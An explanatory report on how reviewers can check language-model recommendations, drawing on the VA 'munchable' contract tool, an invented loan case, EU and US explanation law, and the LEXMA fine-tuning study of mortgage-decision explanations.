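# Explaining language-model answers to human reviewers: fine-tuning, source retrieval, low temperature and visible reasoning

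## What a reviewer needs to ask of a model's answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use such models to draft recommendations, such as whether to grant a loan or which contract to end. Usually a person, the reviewer, has to accept, change or reject the recommendation before it takes effect, or examine it afterwards. An explanation is any account given to a person of why the model produced its output. It can be a paragraph the model writes, a set of source documents, or the result of a researcher's test. How much a reviewer can check depends on the explanation, and ranges from a good deal to almost nothing.

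### A tool for cancelling contracts

In March 2025 the software engineer Sahil Lavingia joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, and began work at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. By his second day Lavingia had written a script that asked an OpenAI model whether each contract was "munchable", his word for a contract to cancel. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, and published its findings that June.

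The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reprints the prompt, in which Lavingia told the model to spare "direct patient care" and mark anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care", but gave no rule for counting the layers. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 agreements at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. For one contract, which covered the upkeep of ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, it returned "not found" in every field but still gave the verdict "munchable". Its stated reason was that the contract met the criteria because there was no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and the work was assumed to be administrative.

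Lavingia told ProPublica that he handed his list to VA employees and that no contract ended "without human review". Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" in a statement that ProPublica quoted. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, but this does not show that the model's answers determined any of those cancellations.

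Outsiders know little about how those reviews went. Lavingia, in *DOGE Days*, describes a script that collected the flagged contracts in a spreadsheet "for easy review", and VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Better records exist for the weeks before he arrived. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), which covers a report by the VA's inspector general, officials received 1,049 contract actions on 21 February 2025 and had less than 11 hours to review them, obtain approvals and report back. An internal email that also predates the tool limited the defence of a contract to 255 characters. Even so, Heckman (2026) reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the VA generally complied with the requirements for terminating contracts. These records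 don't show how staff treated the model's list a few weeks later, but they suggest that an agency can meet its procedural duties while its reviewers have very little time to test a reason.

One objection from that February did succeed. After the VA's secretary announced nearly $2 billion in cancellations, the acting undersecretary for health, Steven Lieberman, identified more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention. The Spokesman-Review reports that a senior contracting official then halted all terminations in progress. Lieberman could object because he knew what the contracts paid for. A reviewer who has only a model's paragraph is in a weaker position and first needs to know how models produce such paragraphs.

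### How a model writes an answer, and then a reason

In an invented loan application, a self-employed courier asks a bank for €18,000 over five years to buy a van. Her net income is €2,900 a month, her existing debts cost €640 a month, and at 8 per cent interest the new loan would add €365. She has traded for 14 months and paid one credit-card bill late, 20 months ago. Under the bank's written policy, debt payments may take up to 40 per cent of net income, and self-employed applicants need 24 months of trading unless a guarantor signs. A language model receives the file and the policy and outputs: "Refuse. Debt payments would take too large a share of the applicant's income." A loan officer must decide whether to sign the refusal.

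Software first cuts the file and the policy into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The model then combines these lists through many layers of arithmetic. In the central operation, self-attention, each token's numbers become a weighted sum of the numbers for other tokens in the text, as Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out in their survey of the field. The last layer yields a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary as the next piece of text. Suppose that for the first word of the recommendation these are 0.93 for "Refuse", 0.05 for "Approve" and 0.02 for everything else. The software draws one token in line with the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the token after it. For an input x and an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the probability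 of the whole answer is therefore a product:

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the text so far, including whatever the model has just written. In the courier's case, the model wrote "Refuse" first, so that word was already part of its input when it wrote the sentence about debt. If it had sampled "Approve", as it would about one time in twenty, it would most likely have followed with a sentence about why the application was sound.

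If a loan officer now types "Why did you refuse?", the model repeats the same procedure and returns a probable continuation of the input, which now includes its first answer and the new question. It has no written log of the earlier calculation. It does process the earlier text again, or reuse stored numbers from the first pass, so a truthful reply is possible. But nothing in the procedure ensures that the reply describes what those numbers did, and a reason that people commonly give for refusing loans is a probable continuation whether or not it applied here. If the officer pasted the whole exchange into another company's model and asked the same question, that model would quite possibly return an equally fluent reason, even though it took no part in the decision.

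### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It can easily be one without the other, because a reader judges plausibility from the text alone, while faithfulness depends on what happened inside the model.

To find out whether debt really drove the courier's refusal, the loan officer can alter one fact at a time and run the model repeatedly. These results are invented too:

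| Change to the file | Debt payments as a share of income | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 19 |
| Existing debt payments fall from €640 to €200 a month | 19% | 19 |
| Trading history rises from 14 to 30 months | 35% | 1 |
| A guarantor signs | 35% | 18 |

Reducing the debt doesn't change the number of refusals, while lengthening the trading history almost eliminates them. The sentence about debt was plausible, since banks do refuse people for owing too much, but it was not faithful. The recommendation still agrees with the bank's policy, because the courier has traded for less than 24 months and has no guarantor. A correct output can therefore come with a false explanation, and a courier who believes that explanation will pay off her credit card, apply again a month later, and be refused again.

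An explanation can also be faithful but unacceptable. Suppose the refusals had disappeared when the officer changed the applicant's trade from courier to florist. "Refused because she is a courier" would then be a faithful explanation, though no loan officer would accept it as a ground for refusal. Such an explanation is valuable because it shows the reviewer that the model relied on a bad factor. A method that always produces respectable reasons will hide the cases that a reviewer most needs to find.

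The ceiling-lift contract is harder to classify. Its justification stated that evidence was missing and that the rest was assumption. That may have been faithful, if the model had nothing to go on and fell back on cancellation as a default, but nobody can tell from the sentence alone. A reviewer could have noticed how little the wording varied from contract to contract. ProPublica found some form of the phrase "direct patient care" in nearly every justification. A reviewer can learn little about any one contract from a phrase that turns up in almost every case, including one where the model had extracted no facts. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw IT contracting at the US Treasury, told the newsroom that AI "gives convincing looking answers that are frequently wrong".

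Research on explanation often aims to build trust. Atakishiyev and colleagues define trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, and they hold that explanations, suitably used, might foster it. Trust is an awkward goal for a reviewer because a plausible explanation can increase willingness to believe even when it is unfaithful. The result may be overreliance, which means accepting an output when it is wrong. A reviewer is better served by an explanation that raises confidence in sound answers and lowers it in unsound ones.

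### Explaining one output and explaining a model

Some researchers try to explain a model as a whole, by studying how its components store information or which internal pathways carry out a type of task. Atakishiyev and colleagues call this mechanistic interpretability and distinguish it from local explainability, which concerns a model's output in a particular case. They summarise a proposal by Singh and colleagues that counts four things as local explanation: scores for how much each part of the input contributed, an account in ordinary language, a chain of thought (the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer), and documents that ground the answer. The loan officer needs a local explanation, because even a perfectly accurate description of how language models handle credit files in general would not explain why this courier was refused.

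The difference mattered in practice at the VA. In late March 2025, Lavingia published a version of his script with the approval of Elon Musk, who ran DOGE. Contractors then wrote to him, some hoping to protect their contracts and others to learn why they had lost them. They could learn the criteria and the 10,000-character limit from the code, but not which criteria had counted against their own contracts or whether VA staff had followed the model at all.

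However, looking at many answers together exposes faults that no single explanation would. An official who looked at one row of the list would have seen a value of $34 million and had no special reason to doubt it, but the repetition of that value across some 1,100 agreements reveals the error. According to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*, ProPublica's reporters had both the code and results from early runs, so they could compare the instructions with the output. They also noticed that the prompt's "clarifications based on past analysis errors" dealt only with contracts that the model had failed to mark. Lavingia thought these lines probably came from a session in which a colleague found the script not aggressive enough. Every correction pushed towards more cancellations. This bias matters to anyone reading a single verdict, but it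 appears in none of the justifications.

### Four questions for a single answer

A reviewer needs to ask what material the answer is based on. At the VA, it was often only the first few pages of a contract. Some contract values came from outdated versions of a contract, and others from an irrelevant number on the page, although public databases such as USASpending had the correct figures. The prompt also required the model to consider whether maintenance prices seemed reasonable, but included no prices for comparison. When the input lacks the necessary information, a model can still produce an answer from patterns it learned in training, and that answer looks no different from one based on a document. The loan officer should therefore check whether the model received the complete bank statements and the current edition of the policy. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because a list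 of the documents supplied does not show which of them affected the answer.

A reviewer normally sees only one of the many answers a model could have given, and so needs to ask whether the same input would give the same answer again. If the probability of a refusal is 0.93, two runs on the courier's file will disagree about 13 per cent of the time. If it is 0.6, they will disagree 48 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. The officer sees the same recommendation on the screen in both cases. Instability is a problem of fairness as well as accuracy, since two couriers with identical files could get different results from the bank. A stable answer can still be wrong, because a model that receives only the opening pages of a contract may make the same mistake on every run.

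Even when the material is complete and stable, the reviewer has to ask what steps lead from it to the conclusion. For the courier, the steps are short. Payments of €640 and €365 come to €1,005, which is 35 per cent of €2,900 and within the 40 per cent limit. But the courier has traded for 14 months rather than the required 24, and no guarantor has signed, so the policy requires a refusal. A reviewer who sees these steps can tell at once that the model's stated reason contradicts the policy and that a different reason supports the same result. The VA justifications tended to omit such steps. One went from the observation that a contract supplied internet connections to the claim that the VA "could likely" do the work in-house, and then to the label "munchable". It left out who would do the work, and Lavingia himself told ProPublica that the VA was under a hiring freeze. Another described certain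 services as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" and still marked them as administrative support, although the prompt expressly exempted compliance audits of medical billing. A written comparison with the list of exemptions would have shown the conflict.

When a reviewer can check a decision completely and the steps are sound, it matters little whether the model followed them. The officer can verify the courier's arithmetic against the file and sign on that basis, wherever the arithmetic came from. It matters more as the checking becomes less complete. A physician with ten minutes cannot rework a diagnosis from the raw data and has to take some steps on trust. An auditor who wants to know how the model will treat the next thousand applicants needs the factors that actually drive its answers, because those factors will affect later cases too, and a reasonable argument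 written for one file may not.

Finally, a reviewer needs to ask what change in the facts would change the answer. This question is the most directly useful one to the courier, who may be entitled to an explanation under European Union law, and it gives the reviewer a test that does not depend on the model's own account. In the invented results, a guarantor's signature barely reduces the refusals, although the policy says it should make up for the short trading history. The officer has found a fault, because the model applies the rule but ignores the exception. The same test would have suited the ceiling lifts. The contract described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients", and the prompt exempted the maintenance of critical medical equipment. If someone had added that description to the input and run the script again, a changed verdict would have pointed to missing text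 as the cause. An unchanged verdict would have pointed to a more serious problem.

The test can miss factors that matter. If heavy debt and a short trading history were each enough for a refusal, changing only one would still leave a refusal, and a careless reviewer might conclude that neither mattered. The number of possible changes also grows quickly with the length of the file, so someone must choose which facts to vary, and the test will miss any factor they leave out. A single rerun after each change can also mislead because answers differ from run to run, so the officer's table counts refusals over 20 runs.

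Developers offer several remedies for opaque answers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards, and can teach it to give decisions and reasons in the form that a bank or hospital wants. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from, so that a reviewer can trace a claim to a source. Temperature controls how far a model departs from its most probable next token, and a low setting makes repeated answers more alike. Visible reasoning is the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. It gives the reviewer intermediate steps to inspect, but those steps may not have produced the answer.

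## A refused phone contract: what EU law says an explanation must contain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, which had found her financial standing insufficient. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that result, and the dispute over what it had to tell her went through several Austrian authorities and courts. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided on 27 February, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what EU law requires of such an explanation.

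CK's claim rests on Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation takes an automated decision about her. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to supply that information. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The court found that she could not understand from this how the score came about.

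A small invented scorecard shows why. Suppose an agency awards up to 100 points each for an applicant's age, address and length of residence, takes the average, and requires 55 to pass:

score = (80 + 10 + 60) / 3 = 50

The factors do have equal weight, but an applicant who is told only that cannot work out that her address led to the refusal, or that an address worth 25 points would have raised her score to exactly 55.

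The 2019 ruling became final, but Vienna's city council declined to enforce it because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert said she should receive at least the personal data the company had processed, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

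The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, but its actual assessment had led to the refusal of her contract. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's information was untrue, and said the right of access would be worthless if companies could answer with incorrect information. It therefore asked the Court of Justice what counts as "meaningful" information, and whether a person must be able to verify that the decision was based on what the company told her.

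### Between a formula and a phrase

The GDPR requires "useful" information in its Dutch version, "relevant" information in the Romanian and "important" information in the Spanish, and the Court of Justice of the European Union treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the purpose of the requirement. The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision and express their own view, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The Court therefore derived a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person tell which of her data the company used.

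A complex formula on its own fails this test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must give an explanation even if its system is complex. The Court did not rule on vague descriptions in general, but it held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it had arrived at the "actual" assessment, and a phrase about equal weighting doesn't do that. An adequate explanation must therefore be shorter than the expert's list and much more specific than the company's phrase.

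The judges wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. In the invented scorecard, that would mean telling the applicant that an address worth 25 points would have secured the contract, without showing her the formula. This answers the last of the reviewer's four questions. The Court suggested this method but did not require it, and a company using it could choose to report only the least embarrassing variation, leaving out a factor that mattered more.

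The company's original defence, trade secrecy, succeeded only in part. A company that invokes a trade secret must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts disputes about when and how these consultations should happen, and more work for the authorities. The procedure also matters for verification, because a judge or regulator can inspect material withheld from CK.

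### The same test for a language model

The duty to explain falls on the organisation that controls the use of the data. In the invented loan case, the bank can therefore replace the model's sentence about the courier's debts with its own explanation, as long as that explanation describes what happened.

Publishing the model's weights would be like handing over the formula, except that a large model has billions of weights. A log of every arithmetical operation would be the detailed description of all the steps. The officer's experiment, in which she changed one fact at a time, is the most promising material for an explanation. The bank could use it to write that 30 months of trading would almost certainly have changed the recommendation, and that lower debts would not have. The courier can understand that and act on it. The bank can write it without knowing how the model works internally,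 but only if it has kept the file, the instructions and the exact version of the model.

A citation to a bank statement or to a clause of the lending policy helps to identify the data and the rule, but it meets the legal test only if the model relied on the cited passage. A citation to the clause on debt would have misled the courier just as the sentence did. A low temperature supplies none of the required content, because hearing that the model would refuse her again teaches her nothing about her case. It can help the bank test the model, because when answers vary less, the bank needs fewer runs to see whether changing a fact alters the result.

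A written chain of thought comes closest in form to the explanation the law requires, because it can set out the facts, the rule and the conclusion, roughly as a good letter of refusal would. If it runs to many pages, however, it starts to resemble the exhaustive account that the Court rejected. A summary is easier to read, but the bank then has to show both that the summary matches the reasoning and that the reasoning matches the decision.

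On the wording of the judgment, an unfaithful explanation would not be enough, because the person is entitled to the procedure and principles "actually applied". A reason that played no part in the decision is not information about the logic involved, however clear or respectable it is. CK's case supports this reading. The Court said that if the real assessment differed from the one the company had disclosed, the company had to explain the difference and how it had obtained the real result.

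This is hard to enforce when a false explanation is plausible. CK had reason to be suspicious because a very good score is inconsistent with a refusal. The courier's false explanation fits her refusal, so nothing in the letter would prompt her to complain. The Court gave her no way to test it herself and did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores. An authority could rerun the model with altered facts, but someone would first have to doubt the explanation enough to ask.

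The bank could also argue that a loan officer took the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court read this broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning may well apply to an officer who signs whatever the model recommends. If the officer really examines each file, Article 22 probably does not apply, and the courier would need another law.

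### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness (Annex III). A slide in *Die KI-VO im Omnibus* (Schöbel, 2026) assigns the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) and those in Article 86 to the deployer (the organisation that uses it).

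Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to interpret an output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse it. Both articles help the loan officer more than the applicant. Neither expressly requires a faithful explanation, although an officer who receives a false reason can hardly interpret the output correctly.

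Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles the applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that legislators deliberately made the right wider than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. In their view, it covers in principle any use of an output that could substantially influence the result. A human reviewer's involvement does not by itself remove the right.

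For the courier, a truthful explanation might be that the model recommended refusal, and that the officer compared the file with the policy and refused because the trading history was too short. This would be adequate even though the reason in the model's output was false, as long as the officer made that comparison. If she only read the sentence about debt and signed, the same explanation would misdescribe the system's role.

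The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the application of Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
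| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |

For regulated products, the European Parliament and Council also allowed the European Commission to limit duties such as those in Articles 13 and 14 where product law already gives equivalent protection. Article 86 applies to these products only if their use also appears in Annex III.

It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* has no special date for Chapter IX, so on paper the right already exists. But the right concerns the output of a high-risk system, and Article 6 contains the rule that makes a listed system high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* includes these classification rules among the provisions that wait until December 2027. Wendehorst and Dorffner, who wrote before the amendment, report that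 most commentators read Article 86 together with the exemptions in Article 6, since the text still requires a "high-risk" system. By the same logic, Article 86 would cover no systems until Article 6 applies, although one could argue that Annex III identifies the systems well enough by itself.

The amended Article 111 further weakens the right. If a high-risk system is already in service when the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act will cover its operators only once the system's design changes significantly. Read literally, this limit also applies to Article 86. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design would owe applicants no explanation under the AI Act in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. For language models, the effect of this limit will depend largely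 on whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant change.

Applicants may also not know that a high-risk system was used on them, and so not know to ask for an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner stress the link between Article 86 and Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when they use such a system on them. That duty is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so it doesn't apply until December 2027 either. Until then, the GDPR gives applicants a stronger basis for asking, at least where no human has seriously reviewed the decision.

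### Two American rules

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused credit applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that a lender using a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.

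A notice that gave the courier's debts as the reason would therefore break the American rule too. A notice that gave the real reason could be very short, because the commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. "Length of self-employment" might be enough, with no mention of 24 months or of the guarantor who could have made up the difference.

In the United States, by contrast, a 2016 statute excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic and the data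 behind it. This test determines whether the FDA regulates a product and gives patients no right to an explanation.

The statute's test is whether a physician can check the grounds for a recommendation, not whether those grounds caused it. A language model that lists the right guideline and the relevant laboratory values could therefore pass even if something else in the record produced its answer. The statute's reference to primary reliance matters most when the physician lacks the time or knowledge to check the grounds.

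### Decisions that may need no explanation

Many people think that duties like these are too demanding, and that an organisation should explain a few grave or contested decisions and otherwise show that its system is accurate. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already works this way to some extent: doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. A general duty to explain may also produce many plausible explanations but few faithful ones. EU law partly reflects this argument, since both the GDPR's rule on automated decisions and Article 86 apply only to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect.

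The consumer federation BEUC disagrees. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that consumers must "always" be able to obtain a meaningful explanation of AI-driven decisions that affect them individually, because otherwise they cannot challenge unfair or mistaken ones. CK's case gives this some support. Her persistence exposed a mismatch between what a credit agency had told her and what it had done, even though a decision about a €10-a-month phone contract may seem too minor to need explaining.

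Accuracy figures are also least reliable for refusals. A bank finds out when a borrower doesn't repay, but not when a courier it rejected would have paid every instalment. That mistake never enters its statistics, and the courier may be the only person with a reason to look for it. Tested accuracy is probably enough for a spam filter, whose errors users can see and correct. But when people are refused credit, work or medical care, a good average gives them no way to show that their case is one of the errors.

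## Fine-tuning a model to explain its decisions: the LEXMA study

A bank that has to give refused applicants a reason could train its model to write better explanations. Cheng, Wang and Ghose tried this with mortgage applications in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026). Their system, LEXMA, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion weights. It was trained to approve or deny applications and to explain each decision in one style for loan officers and another for applicants. Both groups preferred its explanations to those of the model before fine-tuning. How much that preference should matter to a reviewer depends on what the training rewarded.

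### How the training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples, each consisting of an input and the answer the model should give. For every token of the example answer, the software reads off the probability that the model assigned to it, and adds up a loss:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

A token the model gave a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the loss, and one it gave 0.9 adds 0.1. The software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights to lower it, and moves on to the next examples. The model learns to imitate the example text, including the reasons in it. The loss does not depend on whether those reasons are related to how the model reaches a decision.

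Adjusting all four billion weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps them fixed and trains a small addition. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers. LoRA replaces such a table W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,000 rows and columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At a "rank" of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 128,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W. The additions form an adapter, which engineers can switch on or off.

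Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, and needs only a way to score answers. The model writes several answers to the same input, and the software compares each answer's reward r with the average of the group. In LEXMA's version, the advantage of answer j in a group of G is:

Aⱼ = rⱼ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

Suppose the model writes four answers to the courier's loan application, and three of them make the decision that the bank's policy requires. If the reward is 1 for that decision and 0 for the other, the average reward is 0.75.

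| Reason written | Decision | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her debts are too high | Refuse | 1 | +0.25 |
| She has traded for under 24 months and has no guarantor | Refuse | 1 | +0.25 |
| Her income covers the payments | Approve | 0 | −0.75 |
| She paid a credit-card bill late | Refuse | 1 | +0.25 |

Training then raises the probability of every token in the three refusals and lowers the probability of every token in the approval. (The usual version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives advantages of +0.58 for the refusals and −1.73 for the approval.) If all four decisions were right, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the file. Training keeps the changes small by capping how much a single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and by penalizing drift from the earlier version of the model.

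A reward for correct decisions depends only on the decision, so the model receives the same reward for the same decision whether it gives the wrong reason, debt, or the right one, trading history.

### A million mortgage applications

American lenders report their mortgage applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. Cheng and colleagues took more than a million records from 2024, covering applications that lenders had approved or denied, and turned the 41 facts in each record into a short text. They treated the lender's decision as the correct one, so the model learned to reproduce lenders' past behaviour, including their mistakes. Lenders had approved about 75 per cent of the applications, but the researchers used equal numbers of approvals and denials for training.

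The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 cases, with example explanations written by GPT-5, a much larger OpenAI model. When GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, the researchers told it that it was wrong and asked it to try again, which revealed the lender's decision because there were only two options. The prompt also told GPT-5 to write the new message "as if this is the initial evaluation". LEXMA therefore learned to explain partly from justifications of decisions that GPT-5 had first got wrong. If GPT-5 did about as well on the training cases as it later did on the test cases, it needed a second attempt for roughly a third of the training cases.

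The second stage used GRPO to train one adapter on 15,000 more cases, with a reward of 1 if the model's decision matched the lender's and 0 if it didn't. The model always writes private reasoning first, then the explanation, then the decision. Explanations for loan officers have no separate reward, so any focus on risk in them comes from GPT-5's examples and the reward for correct decisions.

The third stage trained a second adapter on 1,000 cases, only for messages to applicants. A message earns one point if its Flesch–Kincaid grade, which is calculated from sentence length and syllables per word, is 8 or lower. It earns up to one more point for politeness, calculated as four times the share of the text taken up by phrases such as "thank you" and "please", capped at 1. The reward at this stage doesn't depend on whether the decision is correct or what reason the message gives.

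### Better decisions, and an unplanned change

The researchers compared LEXMA with GPT-5, the untrained Qwen model and several conventional statistical methods. They reported accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's approvals that lenders had also approved) with recall (the share of lenders' approvals that the model also approved). The first row below is derived from the 75 per cent approval rate and is not from the study.

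| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving everyone | about 0.75 | about 0.86 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B, officer prompt | 0.627 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5, officer prompt | 0.639 | 0.730 |
| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.858 |
| LEXMA, for applicants | 0.825 | 0.893 |
| LEXMA, for officers | 0.845 | 0.897 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.875 | 0.917 |
| Gradient boosting (also trees) | 0.881 | 0.922 |

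Both language models that weren't fine-tuned did worse than a rule of approving everyone. LEXMA beat that rule by seven to ten points after only about 38 hours of training on two graphics cards. The tree methods were still more accurate, though they don't write explanations.

The politeness training was supposed to change only the wording, but it also made the model approve more people. For applicants, precision fell from 0.898 to 0.830 while recall rose from 0.889 to 0.967. The F1 score stayed at 0.893, and Cheng and colleagues describe the measures of correctness as "essentially unchanged". In 1,000 typical applications, lenders would have denied about 250. Based on the precision and recall figures, the model approved about 76 of those 250 before the politeness training and about 149 after it, so wrong approvals nearly doubled. A likely cause is that the message comes before the decision,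 and a warm message makes "Approved" a more probable next word, although the adapter may also have shifted the decision directly.

The officers' version would approve about 740 of the same 1,000 applications, and the applicants' version about 870. The officer and the applicant would therefore receive opposite decisions in at least 130 cases, even though both versions are supposed to follow the same decision rule.

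### What the ratings measured

Three loan professionals with at least 14 years' experience each compared the trained and untrained models' explanations for ten applications. They preferred the trained model's explanation in 24 of 30 comparisons. Another 110 people, recruited online, judged the messages to applicants and preferred the trained model's message in 418 of 536 comparisons. Both groups gave marks from 1 to 5.

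| Raters | Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan professionals | Focus on relevant risks | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Loan professionals | Appropriateness of the decision | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Loan professionals | How well it conveys the reason | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Online raters | Clarity | 3.84 | 4.21 |
| Online raters | Trustworthiness | 3.74 | 4.14 |
| Online raters | Practical next steps | 3.44 | 4.05 |
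| Online raters | Satisfaction | 3.69 | 4.45 |

All of these measure plausibility. The raters saw a summary of the application and two texts. They could tell whether a reason fit the application, but not whether it had influenced the model, because they could not rerun the model.

The ratings also reflect the decision itself, not only the quality of the explanation. Among the professionals, the largest gain was for the appropriateness of the decision, which is expected because the untrained model was wrong more than a third of the time. Online raters chose which message they would rather receive. On the test files the trained model approved about 87 per cent of applications and the untrained one about 58 per cent, so if the rated files were similar, more of the trained model's messages carried good news. The politeness ratings suggest that this mattered. Raters found the trained model more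 polite, 4.59 against 4.12, although the researchers' count of polite phrases averaged 0.223 for both models.

*Domaino1s*, by Chu, Tan and colleagues (2025), shows even more clearly that a model can give plausible explanations without being very accurate. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on 2,000 examples of step-by-step financial reasoning by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and another on 2,000 legal examples. GPT-4o then scored the results from 1 to 7 for completeness, safety and factual accuracy. The financial model scored 6.36, the highest of all the models tested, for explaining its forecasts of whether a share would rise or fall the next day. Those forecasts were right 51.98 per cent of the time. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o could give high marks to a wrong answer if the reasoning was clear.

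When the researchers removed essential conditions from the questions, their legal model mostly declined to answer, which a reviewer would welcome. A competing legal model still answered and got 26 per cent right. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a model to report that its material is incomplete. The VA's contract tool failed to do this when it found nothing in a contract and labelled it "munchable".

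### An aim that nobody tested

Cheng and colleagues want faithful explanations, so they have the model write its explanation before its decision, rather than to justify a decision it has already given. This order helps to some extent, because the decision depends on text that includes the explanation, and a reward for a correct decision also reinforces the explanation that preceded it.

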